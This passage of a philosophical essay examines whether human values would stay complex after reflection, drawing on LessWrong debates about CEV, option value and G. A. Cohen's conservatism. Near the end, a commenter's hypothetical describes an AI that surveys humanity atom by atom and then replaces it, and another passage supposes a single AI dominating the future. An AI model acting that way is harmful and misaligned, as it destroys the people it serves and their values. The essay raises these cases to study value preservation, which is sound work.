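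Particularists can also reply that the pattern exists only for those who share human reactions. A child may learn the word "cruel" because she already minds what other people mind, even if cruel acts have nothing in common that she could describe without moral words. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness, and *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) gives a limited defence of it against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that factors that aren't specific to evaluation can explain why moral words seem shapeless.

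If shapelessness is real, it supports keeping the details of human values. Following even a short rule against humiliating people requires knowing what they find humiliating, which depends on pride, status and what sort of teasing counts as friendly. People couldn't discard all this detail as accidental and still expect the rule to work.

### Simple principles about complicated wants

Even if simple moral theories are more likely to be true, it doesn't follow that simple wants matter more. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, but that doesn't imply that there are few stars or that they form a neat pattern. The law relates the force between two bodies to their masses and the distance between them. Astronomers have to use observation to find out where the bodies are.

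Moral principles can have the same structure. "Keep your promises" is short, but what it requires depends on what people have promised. If a daughter promises her father to play a certain tune at his funeral, she has to play it, however arbitrary his choice.

Respect for what each person cares about is an even clearer case. Suppose the correct principle is to weigh each person's concerns in proportion to how much that person cares about them. Stating this principle to someone who knows human life might take a few hundred bits. But if each of eight billion people has 10,000 bits of concerns that nobody else shares, a full description of what the principle protects takes 80 trillion bits. Someone who adopted the principle because it was simple would have to preserve far more detail than anyone could list.

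The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains what counts as success in the stock market, but it is a poor guide for an investor, who needs to know about particular companies. Likewise, a principle of respect can explain why a man's choice of funeral tune matters, but his daughter still has to know which tune he wanted.

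To exclude idiosyncratic concerns, the principle would need an extra clause, such as "except for concerns that take more than 200 bits to describe". The clause would make the principle longer, and it would look as ad hoc as an exception for promises to the rich. To the extent that simplicity is evidence of moral truth, it is evidence against adding the clause.

Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, doesn't need the clause because it gives no weight to people's other concerns. It is about as short as the principle of respect, and which is shorter may depend on the language they are stated in, so simplicity can't settle the choice between them. People have to consider cases, such as a woman whose friends only pretend to like her. If she never finds out and enjoys their company just as much, a hedonist has to say that the pretence makes her no worse off. Most people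 would probably disagree, and anyone who thinks their reaction is a mistake needs a reason to distrust it other than that it complicates the theory.

The principle of respect protects a detail only while someone cares about it, so it would also have to rule out tampering with people's wants, making it slightly longer. Even then, it would let people give up a taste or an attachment if they stopped caring about it after learning more and thinking longer.

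## Which values people would keep after reflection

In a 2011 LessWrong post, Dai questioned whether people's values would still be complex after they had learned more and thought longer. He accepted Yudkowsky's argument that evolution had left people with a complicated mass of drives, but that argument is about what people seem to want now. Dai saw no particular reason to expect the values they would endorse in reflective equilibrium to be complex too. He suggested that much of what looks like human value might be "mere behavior" that people would discard after enough reflection.

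In 2011 Dai suggested that many of the idiosyncrasies might not be values at all. He confirmed to a commenter that this differed from his 2008 claim, in which he treated them as real values that people might have to sacrifice. Giving up a real value is a loss even if the sacrifice is wise, but people who give up a habit they never endorsed lose nothing by their own standards.

### What the commenters meant by reflection

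Dai took the distinction between values and behaviour from posts by Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain. If a man keeps going back to a slot machine but wishes he didn't, his gambling is only behaviour, and his wish to stop is a better guide to what he values. One commenter summarised Alexander's test as whether a drive is "egosyntonic", roughly meaning that the person is comfortable with it as part of who they are.

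To explain reflective equilibrium, Dai quoted Yudkowsky's description of morality as "a project of renormalizing intuition". People have intuitions about what is desirable, which actions are right, what to do when these intuitions conflict, and how to turn them into general principles. Reflection uses some of these intuitions to correct others. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky wrote that in morality "there is nothing else to argue from". He counted even a basic rule of logic as an intuition, though one that still seems right after people formalize it and check its consequences.

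Suppose a man gives money to a beggar who makes him laugh and walks past one who doesn't, then remembers that he believes in treating equally needy people alike. He could start giving to both, decide that a good joke deserves a reward, or give up his belief in equal treatment. He has only his other intuitions to guide him, so a man who trusts general principles will probably choose differently from one who trusts his reactions to particular cases.

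One commenter imagined a more drastic process, in which a mind keeps rewriting itself without limits. Others doubted that reflection has a stable end point, or only one, and Dai shared these doubts. He used reflective equilibrium only as an example of how someone's real values might differ from their behaviour. That possibility is enough for his criticism of the evolutionary argument, because we can't work out which drives people would endorse from where those drives came from.

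### Boredom and sympathy

A commenter asked Dai whether, with enough time to reflect, he would really discard boredom, sympathy for other conscious humans, or the desire not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent". The commenter predicted that most people who say they want simple values wouldn't agree to lose these.

Dai replied that it seemed at least plausible that he might discard boredom. He felt it, but he sometimes wished he didn't get bored so easily, so he didn't want to turn it into a preference as it stood. He thought he might dislike a future in which everyone could enjoy the same thing over and over, and the reason seemed to be an aversion to things that look too easy. The only explanation he could find for this aversion was that it signals to others that he likes a challenge, and he didn't want to base his real preferences on that.

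In 2009, he had explained boredom as a guard against getting stuck. On this account, a mind with a better way of noticing that it was stuck could do without boredom. The account could explain how people came to have the lasting desire for novelty that Yudkowsky thought essential, but they may still want variety for its own sake.

Dai said the other two examples were similar for him. If he thought about them for long enough, it became unclear why he would want to keep them. He added that "keep" and "discard" might be the wrong words. In his view, people have to create preferences out of their intuitions, so they need a reason to create a preference but not to leave one out.

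This choice of default can matter more than any of the reasons. Suppose a woman examines 1,000 of her inclinations and finds good reasons to endorse 50, good reasons to reject another 50, and nothing decisive about the other 900. She ends up with 950 values if she keeps everything she has no good reason to reject, but only 50 if she follows Dai's rule.

Dai's rule can also count against simple values. If a reason has to be some further end, the wish for suffering to end fails the test, as every terminal value does. If a value only has to fit a person's other convictions, sympathy passes easily. A person who discarded sympathy might also have little motive left to care about other people's suffering. Most people would probably think reflection had gone wrong if it led them there, and they would have to take that intuition into account.

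### Liking and approving

A later commenter used another of Alexander's distinctions, between liking something and approving of it, to argue that much of the complexity of human values would survive reflection. The commenter thought that a future in which people did only what they approved of would be "dull and puritanical", while one in which they did only what they liked would be pointlessly hedonistic. Reflection might simplify what a person approves of, but the commenter doubted that it could simplify what they like.

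The commenter liked reading funny websites but cared more about writing a novel, so the websites were a problem only when they interfered with the novel. On this view, reflection ranks people's desires and seldom removes any. It can even restore a neglected one. The commenter had sometimes decided, after some thought, that the approving part of their mind was "a huge prude" and that they should have more fun. Dai's answers about boredom and sympathy, by contrast, make reflection seem only to take things away.

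What people like can be complicated even when the underlying value is simple, however. Another commenter pointed out that whether food tastes good depends on its fat, salt, texture and temperature, the weather, the eater's culture and what they have eaten that week. Someone who wants people to enjoy their food can state that value in a few words without specifying these details. The details are part of the value only if people would object to eating different food that they enjoyed just as much.

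### Whether simple values are improbable

Vladimir Nesov argued that we should expect human values to be complex even before we know what reflection would do to them. Very few possible values have a short description that doesn't refer to particular things in the world. To have one of those few, a person would need a mind with a clean design governed by that value. But human minds have "a lot of accidental complexity in every joint", and Nesov found it implausible that so much detail would amount to a simple summary. He compared this to expecting the air molecules in a room to stay in one corner, arranged on a regular grid.

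Dai answered that some of the detail is surely irrelevant. Some people with Tourette's syndrome curse at random, and some people become addicted to gambling more easily than others, but these facts hardly seem to be part of what they value. He asked for an argument that a substantial part of the detail matters, even for people who would tend to discard it when they reflect. Nesov replied that he was arguing about where to start before looking at any evidence, and that at that point the idea that values are simple deserved no more attention than the idea that the future should contain a perfect replica of himself from 1995.

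Dai's examples give his argument little support, because hardly anyone sees a tic as an expression of what they want, while many people see their sense of humour that way. Reflection could also discard nearly everything and still leave something complex. If a billion bits of detail in a brain affect what someone wants, and reflection removes 99.9% of them, a million bits remain.

Nesov's argument shares a weakness with Yudkowsky's argument that most strings don't compress. Counting possible values doesn't show how much people would simplify their values when they reflect, because that depends on their psychology. Air spreads through a room because nothing pushes the molecules into a corner, but water vapour on a freezing window forms regular crystals because forces between the molecules favour that arrangement. Reflection may similarly favour simpler values, since people who reflect often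 look for general principles and try to get rid of exceptions. Another commenter similarly objected that much of mathematics tends to be simple, so Nesov needed to show that minds don't belong in the same category. Nesov is still right that we shouldn't assume simplicity from the start.

### The questions hedonism leaves open

Someone who expects to end up with simple values may have hedonism in mind, or another form of utilitarianism. One commenter replied that even these theories have many independent parts, and that changing one of them can lead to dramatically different preferences. For example, a hedonist has to decide:

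- whether two computers running the same happy mind contain twice as much happiness as one
- whether a program can become ten times as valuable by storing a larger number in its memory
- how much a mind's moral value falls as someone gradually strips away its intelligence and memory
- whether to add up everyone's wellbeing, average it or combine it in some other way
- how to compare outcomes in an infinite universe

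The commenter thought that wanting varied experiences or to protect loved ones was "not much more arbitrary" than any hedonism precise enough to answer all these questions. If reflection removed one, it would probably remove the other.

Dai objected that this makes every set of values complex and doesn't show that human values are much more complex than a pleasure maximizer's. But he accepted that it might show people are unlikely to get the values right by writing them directly into a machine.

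Both of them could be right. Suppose hedonism leaves 20 independent yes-or-no questions open. Someone who already understands the questions needs only 20 bits to record the answers, so this part of the theory is short. But there are about a million possible sets of answers. A hedonist who is 90% sure of each answer has only a 12% chance of getting them all right, and may be unable to give any further reason for some of those answers.

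Dai suggested that people with no intuition about one of these questions might be indifferent to the answer rather than uncertain about it. That may be true of minor questions, but it is hard to believe when so much depends on the answer. If copies count fully, the best future might repeat one perfect moment everywhere, but that future would contain hardly more value than the moment itself if they don't.

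Dai also thought that people with strong utilitarian intuitions might do better to work out the exact theory than to work on CEV. The commenter answered that many utilitarians had made little progress in sixty years and had no theory precise enough to put into a machine. Dai replied that they had had little motivation to produce one until recently, and that scientists might still learn how to identify pleasure and pain. Forethought still treated the nature of pleasure as an open question in 2025.

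### Values that defend themselves

The same commenter expected many complex desires to survive reflection because they are self-defending, meaning that having such a desire leads people to object to losing it. For example, a woman considering whether to stop caring about her brother will think about what would happen to him, and because she cares about him now, she has a reason to refuse. People have much less reason to protect a taste for salt, since they can replace it without letting anybody down.

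Another commenter objected that many beliefs also make their holders resist giving them up, and that this is a poor reason to hold them. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may take every denial as evidence of a cover-up. A person who reflected carefully might become suspicious of a value that produced this resistance and discard it as a mistaken theory. This is a good objection to treating the resistance as a justification, but the first commenter was predicting what people would keep. That prediction seems reasonable for attachments to particular people, though it would be less reliable for someone who trusted a method of reflection more than their own attachments.

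A preference for simple values can also become hard to correct through reflection. Someone who has it will see each detail their values lose as an improvement, and by the time they question the preference, they may have few other values left to judge it by.

### Two people who start almost alike

The commenter who imagined minds rewriting themselves concluded that the result would depend heavily on where they started. A stupid person, for example, would "just end up someplace stupid". The commenter would first strengthen their safeguards against simplifying their values, while Dai would first weaken his, so the two could end up with very different values.

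Dai agreed, and added that people could diverge just by thinking, especially if they began with different intuitions about how to reflect. He found this fairly obvious and was confused that Yudkowsky didn't acknowledge it when he wrote about CEV. Yudkowsky relied heavily on the idea that humans share the same basic psychology. Dai thought a shared psychology might give people similar drives but wasn't enough to make them endorse the same ones.

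A simple model shows how a small difference could grow. Suppose a person has a large number of intuitions about how to reflect, and a fraction s of them favour simplifying. In each round of reflection, she reconsiders every intuition by picking three at random from the previous round and going with the majority. The fraction that favours simplifying then becomes

s³ + 3s²(1 − s) = 3s² − 2s³

Two people who follow this rule might start at 45% and 55%:

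| Round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | 39% | 61% |
| 4 | 26% | 74% |
| 6 | 8% | 92% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

They began almost alike and used the same rule, but one ended up wanting to keep nearly every detail and the other wanted to simplify nearly everything. Neither made a mistake by the standards they had at the time.

They might agree under a different rule. If the evidence moved each of them halfway towards 30% in every round, both would end up close to 30% wherever they began. Nobody knows which rule is more like real reflection. Dai said that reflecting on moral intuitions seems to make people's views diverge more than converge, and another commenter asked him for examples.

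Learning might bring some people's values closer together. One commenter suggested that people might lose the intuition that values should be simple if they better understood human psychology, which can make complicated things seem simple, or if they saw that the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts and not to values. Learning could also weaken an attachment to detail. This might happen to Dai if he came to see his dislike of easy things as only a way to impress people. Another participant wanted an equilibrium as close as possible to the values they already endorsed, and thought it might be complex because those values were.

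Dai concluded that if Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument were sound, anyone who thought their own values were simple would be objectively wrong, but that without it, defenders of complexity might only be able to say that such people's plans are bad by the defenders' own values. That seems too weak, because people can also be wrong about where their own reflection would lead. A man may expect to end up caring only about pleasure, and then find that he can't endorse a future without friendship.

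### Deciding for everyone

People may have to build powerful machines before anyone has finished reflecting. One commenter pointed out that if your values are simple but you don't know what they are, your knowledge about them is still complicated, and you would have to give an AI that complicated knowledge. Dai replied that if the answer might be simple, there is some chance of finding it within a few decades and writing it directly into an AI, so coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is no longer obviously the best approach. He preferred to work on the philosophical questions of what values are and how to reason about them.

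A commenter, cousin_it, suggested that an AI would need to know a lot about people even for a smaller task, such as making a cheeseburger without burning up the world or killing the neighbour's dog for meat. Dai proposed an alternative in which the AI would count it as bad for anything consequential except the cheeseburger to cross a certain boundary. This would protect the dog only if it was on the other side. Dai also said that what he really wanted might take less information to describe than a particular task, because an AI that performs a task has to leave the rest of the world as it was.

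Even if Dai's own values turned out to be simple, other people's might not. CEV is meant to act only on wants that people would predictably share after reflection. Suppose half of humanity would end up valuing only pleasure, and the other half would value both pleasure and humour. An AI that built only what everyone valued might leave out humour, even though half of humanity wanted it and the other half didn't object to it. If the AI instead left each group enough resources to live as it liked, humour would survive among the people who valued it. A rule that looks neutral can therefore favour simple values, depending on what the AI does when people disagree.

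Carl Shulman argues in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that morality in practice involves both ranking outcomes and finding fair ways for people with different ideologies, or different families to look after, to live together. He thinks that most forms of utilitarianism ignore the second part, and that acting on them with unlimited power would mean ruining nearly everyone now alive. If he is right, someone who sincerely arrives at simple values has learned what she wants and can give up boredom herself, but she isn't entitled to make that choice for everyone else.

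In a later comment on the same forum, Dai wrote that solving such problems seems to require some kind of breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on values, so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing. He also thinks that morality is largely a status game, and that people avoid discussing this because admitting it would lower their status. That would make it harder to learn what people value by asking them to reflect together. Someone might defend a love of challenge to seem brave, or claim to care only about suffering to seem selfless.

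If people don't agree on how to reflect, whoever chooses the default method for everyone also influences how much of the detail in people's values survives. The woman with 1,000 inclinations would keep 950 under one default and 50 under the other. People who disagree about how much simplicity matters are likely to disagree about which default is fair.

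## Whether lost detail could ever be recovered

People who drop a value after reflection may later regret it, and whether they could recover it depends partly on the kind of value. Other creatures that feel pain might well come to believe that suffering is bad even if every human stopped believing it, because the idea takes little to describe and the conditions that lead to it are probably common. But if everyone lost the human sense of humour, along with every record of it, no one could work out what it had been from anything left in the universe. The risk of permanent loss is the strongest argument for taking special care of arbitrary, incompressible values.

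### Which values might return

The argument is about where to put effort. Let w be a value's weight, as in the earlier example of a person with three values, and let r be the probability that the value would return without anyone's help. People who neglect the value then lose w(1 − r) on average. The table combines the weights from that example with invented chances of return:

| Value | Weight | Chance of returning unaided | Average loss from neglect |
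|---|---|---|---|
| Less suffering | 0.5 | 90% | 0.05 |
| Fairness | 0.2 | 60% | 0.08 |
| Humour | 0.3 | 1% | 0.297 |

Humour has a lower weight than the relief of suffering, but we would lose about six times as much by neglecting it. Even if its weight were only 0.1, it would still be the value to protect first. So it may matter most to preserve values that seem unimportant next to the simple ones.

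Being irreplaceable doesn't make something valuable, however. If someone tosses a coin a million times and burns the only record, nobody can ever reconstruct the sequence, but the loss doesn't matter. Irreplaceability strengthens the case for preserving a value only if the value already matters for some other reason.

The chance that a lost value returns also depends on what causes minds to hold it, not only on the length of its description. If minds picked their values by tossing coins to write a description, about 900 out of 10¹⁸ minds would hit on any particular 50-bit value, and almost certainly none would hit on a particular 100-bit one. But real minds get their values from causes. A taste for salt probably appears wherever animals need salt and have trouble finding it, while the pebble-sorters' passion for prime-numbered heaps, which is just as easy to describe, might never appear again.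 The values least likely to return are both long to describe and dependent on one particular history, so it makes sense to consider the two properties together when judging whether a value could be recovered.

A lost value also has to return to someone who can act on it. Dai expected that if a single AI dominated the future, only the most widely shared values on his list, such as power and resources, would survive without special effort. The wish for suffering to end isn't among them. In that scenario, every value in the table has a close to zero chance of returning, so the loss from each is simply its weight, and the relief of suffering comes first again. The argument favours detailed values most clearly in a future with many independent agents, some of whom might rediscover the simple ones.

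### The Deep Blue exchange

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay about fragility argued about whether lost detail could be recovered, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue chose its moves partly with an evaluation function that scored positions using more than 8,000 features.

Tim Tyler, a commenter, disagreed with Yudkowsky's remark that losing the targeting information means losing the good outcome. He replied that someone could throw away all 8,000 parts of Deep Blue's function and still rebuild the machine, knowing only that it was supposed to win at chess. The new parts wouldn't match the old ones, but the machine would do the same job. Tyler thought that trying to preserve the old parts would cripple any attempt to improve the machine. He considered human values implementation details too, not "the real target".

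Deep Blue's history supports his claim about chess. After it lost its 1996 match to Kasparov, its engineers completely redesigned the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. They added some of these features to fix particular problems they had noticed in the match. They could do this because the aim was to win, so a lost game showed them that something was wrong.

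Another commenter answered Tyler by imagining a Deep Blue with emotions that takes joy in carrying out the 8,000 parts of its function, whether or not it wins. Those parts are this machine's target, so losing them would be a disaster for it, and it would have no reason to care that its programmers had wanted it to win. The commenter thought humans are in the same position with the complex values that evolution gave them.

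This answer is right about terminal values. Tyler's plan needs some further aim to rebuild them from, and the obvious candidate is leaving descendants, which natural selection favoured. Engineers who started from that aim might produce creatures that reproduce very successfully and never laugh, and few people would think this had restored what was missing.

Tyler is right about anything people want only as a means. If everyone forgot the rules for queueing, they could invent new ones from a wish to treat one another fairly, and it wouldn't matter if the details changed. Some values are hard to classify. People could replace boredom if it were only a guard against getting stuck, as Dai describes it, but not if they want variety for its own sake.

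Once human values are gone, there is also nothing to reveal a mistake in reconstructing them, as losing a game reveals a mistake in strategy. One commenter on the essay pointed out that writing down a twelve-digit number is much more reliable if you take it a digit at a time and can ask for corrections, but this only works while the other person is still on the line. Someone who tried to reconstruct human humour after it had disappeared could produce a thousand versions and have nobody to ask which was right.

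Yudkowsky gave another reason to think that lost values would stay lost: "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". This applies equally to simple and complex values, since a machine can understand a value without wanting to adopt it.

### The value of waiting

Economists use the term option value for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Option value matters when one choice is permanent and the other isn't. People who keep a value can usually drop it later, but they can't undo dropping one that nobody can rebuild.

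An example with two periods shows how large the gain can be. Suppose a society is considering whether to give up a puzzling old taste. Keeping the taste through the first period costs 5 units of value. Before the second period, people will learn what it is really worth to them from then on. There is a 10% chance that it is worth 100 units and a 90% chance that it is a burden worth −20. The society has three plans to choose from:

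| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the taste now | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it whatever people learn | −5 + 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 | −13 |
| Keep it now and decide later | −5 + 0.1 × 100 | 5 |

If these people had to commit today, they should drop the taste. But waiting is worth 5 units more than dropping it, because the chance to decide later is worth 10 and waiting through the first period loses 5.

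The gain disappears if they don't expect to learn anything, because they would then drop the taste in the second period and have wasted 5 units. The gain also depends on how hard the taste would be to restore. If they could drop it now and rebuild it later using 20 units, dropping it would be worth 0.1 × (100 − 20), or 8, which is better than waiting. Waiting is better only if restoring the taste would take more than 50 units. Option value is therefore a reason to keep values that nobody could rebuild, but a much weaker reason to keep those that people could easily reinvent.

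Losing a value might also damage people's ability to decide whether they want it back. A society without humour could study thousands of hours of recorded comedy and conclude that it wasn't missing anything, and by its members' own standards that might be correct.

The risk Dai worries about can still outweigh all this. If the rest of what these people care about is worth 1,000 units, and keeping the taste raises the chance of losing it by more than half a percentage point, they should drop the taste now. They may find it very hard to tell whether the added risk is that large.

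Option value also counts against making values permanent. In 2009, Dai asked what could justify building a machine with permanent power over everyone and a utility function that its makers derived, by a more or less arbitrary method, from the incoherent values of whoever happened to be alive. Nobody could remove a mistake from such a function. People who want to keep their options open have reason to keep their detailed values in themselves, where they can keep revising them, and to be wary of permanently building any list of values, long or short, into a machine.

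### Values that do harm in the meantime

In the example, waiting led to a loss of 5 units. If the loss had been more than 10, dropping the taste immediately would have been better. Cruelty and hatred of outsiders can easily do that much harm, often to people who don't hold those values themselves.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Patrick and Carl disagreed about what people would lose by removing such a value. Patrick said humans are most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate, and that most readers would prefer to be rid of this trait. Carl asked whether Patrick would also eliminate his special care for family, friends and lovers. Patrick didn't think caring about people close to you requires automatic suspicion of everyone else. He added that hatred of outsiders makes large-scale cooperation harder, but acknowledged that the urge to fight can drive people to extraordinary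 efforts.

Carl objected that these were practical reasons, and that people might deal with the problems in another way. Giving up a large part of one's personality for practical benefits can be a real sacrifice. Patrick replied that he wanted to remove hatred because it constantly conflicted with values he cared about more, including rationality and a wider altruism. Even so, he said he would be very cautious about how anyone did it.

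Patrick's position seems more reasonable. A value can have negative weight, in which case it is better if it is hard to recover. But his caution is justified, because people disagree about where to draw the line between loyalty and hatred of outsiders. Another participant was happy to give up romantic love and saw family as a random group of people assigned by birth. If that person designed a cure for group loyalty, most other people would probably lose something they wanted to keep.

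Harmful values may also be among the most likely to return. Fear of strangers could arise again wherever groups compete for food and territory, so a society that got rid of it might have to keep working to prevent its return. A record of the value is enough for that work. Historians can describe a massacre in detail, and help others recognise the early signs of another, without sharing the hatred that caused it.

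### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value" even when something of greater value could take its place. His reason for keeping things therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone could replace them. Cohen began to develop the argument when somebody proposed that All Souls, his Oxford college, should accept outside money, according to Otsuka's (2012) *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings.

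Cohen distinguished valuing something for the amount of value in it from valuing it as the particular thing it is. A man who would happily swap his Tintoretto painting for a slightly better Picasso may value the Tintoretto, but he doesn't cherish it, because he cares only about how much beauty it has. Cohen thought that anything valuable in itself deserves to be cherished, and that people who cherish a thing have reason to regret its destruction even if something better replaces it. He also described personal value, which comes from a thing's relation to someone, and the idea that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to their own purposes.

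One objection is that only the things people are personally attached to call for cherishing. Sceptics also suspect status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever already exists just because it exists. Cohen admitted that his conservatism accepts less value overall in order to keep valuable things that already exist, so showing that a replacement would do more good doesn't refute him. A better objection would be to show that the intuition behind his view disappears once people correct for the bias.

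Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection, puts Cohen's view into symbols. Let x be the value of an existing thing, y the value of its possible replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that the existing thing gets. People should make the replacement only if

y − x > Δ(x)

If the existing thing's value, x, is 100 and the required margin, Δ(x), is 20, they should keep it when the alternative is worth 110 but replace it when the alternative is worth 130. The figure of 20 is made up for illustration, since Cohen didn't supply one. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen's warning that readers shouldn't expect him to say how far this truth should guide practice when it conflicts with other truths.

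Bader points out that, strangely, people should regret the change before it happens and be glad of it afterwards. Suppose they create the replacement, which is worth 110, anyway. Once it exists, it gets extra weight of its own. If that is also 20, the replacement counts for 130, compared with 120 for the old thing.

Cohen's view gives people a strong reason not to lose a value, but it can also give them a reason not to restore one they have already lost. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to recover a lost value. Suppose a society replaces human humour, worth 100, with another amusement worth 110, and later learns how to restore the original. Cohen's bias now favours the replacement, which counts as 130, so the society would keep it even if the original were worth 125.

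Cohen also didn't explain what to do about existing things that are bad. Bader considers a matching bias towards getting rid of them. If an existing evil of −100 counts as −120, people would accept an evil of −110 in its place. Once that evil exists, it counts as −130, so they would accept one of −120. After ten such steps they would be at −200, having judged every step an improvement. A society eager to get rid of an old hatred could likewise accept a slightly worse one each time. Bader suspects that Cohen went wrong by treating existence as extra value, and that it is more promising to say that existing things have a status people must respect.

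### Whether this covers values

Paintings and colleges are particular things, but many people can share a value such as the love of puns. One woman's love of puns ends when she dies, whatever anyone does to preserve it, but the shared love continues as long as somebody has it. A bias towards particular existing things therefore does little to settle whether to preserve the shared love.

A national constitution is a better comparison than a painting because it can outlast every printed copy. It may be valuable in itself, as an expression of a country's ideals, and still be worth replacing when times change. People could treat a shared sense of humour the same way, letting it develop without wanting anyone to replace it.

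Cohen gives examples of existing things that seem to deserve protection. Sass's *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that people who judge actions by their results can explain many of these examples by counting historical significance as valuable for its own sake. If that applies to values too, it reverses Dai's argument from accident, because the peculiar history that made a taste look dispensable to him would be a reason to keep it. An ancient musical tradition would then have a stronger claim to preservation than last year's fashion.

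O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that judgements about Cohen's own examples don't favour his thesis over ordinary theories of value, although a specially constructed case does, for anyone who shares Cohen's attitude. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) traces the reason for conserving a thing directly to some of its features, or to the value they give it, without needing to appeal to the mere fact that it exists. On that approach, a defender of humour would have to show what makes humour worth keeping, and couldn't just point out that people already have it.

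*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) gives the account that best fits arbitrary values. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, including things of fairly neutral value, and breaking an attachment is painful. That gives others a reason to favour a thing somebody is attached to over a slightly better thing that nobody is attached to yet. This reasoning applies easily to a favourite salty dish or an old family joke. But it doesn't protect against gradual loss, because no one would feel the break if a taste faded over ten generations.

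### Keeping a record instead

A good enough record would make dropping a value reversible, so people would have much less reason to keep every value in force while they decide. Such a record would be hard to make. A library of jokes shows what people laughed at, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that what people do isn't enough to determine what they want. Detailed scans of many brains might contain the missing information.

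Future readers would also have to understand the record. Scholars learned to read Egyptian hieroglyphs using the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Greek, a language they already knew. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, although hundreds of inscriptions survive. If nobody who knew human life remained, a record of human humour would likewise be useless unless it also included most of the background knowledge needed to understand it.

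Even a complete and readable record of human values has no effect unless somebody wants to act on it. In a discussion of superintelligent machines, one commenter imagined an AI that surveys the human race atom by atom and then replaces it with something that wastes less energy. The AI could keep studying people for as long as it liked and have all the information about what they valued, but those values would not affect what happened next.

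A record could do more if later agents also had a lasting wish to consult it and restore what earlier people would have wanted back. Like the principle of respecting what each person cares about, this wish is short to state but could protect an enormous amount of detail. It would still need protecting, because a single AI without it would have no reason to acquire it.

For people who care only about what a value contributes, if humour were restored after a thousand years, the only loss would be what it would have contributed during that time. On Cohen's view, restoration would make up for less, because a perfect copy of a burnt Tintoretto is not the painting that burned. Attachments to particular people are harder still to restore. If a brother and sister have both died, someone might give a new mind her affection for him, but he would not be there to receive it.

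Keeping some people who still hold the value avoids many of these difficulties. A few million people who found human jokes funny could explain the records and notice if the jokes went wrong, and would need only a tiny share of a rich civilization's resources. But if they had no influence outside their own territory, humour would continue to guide decisions only there.
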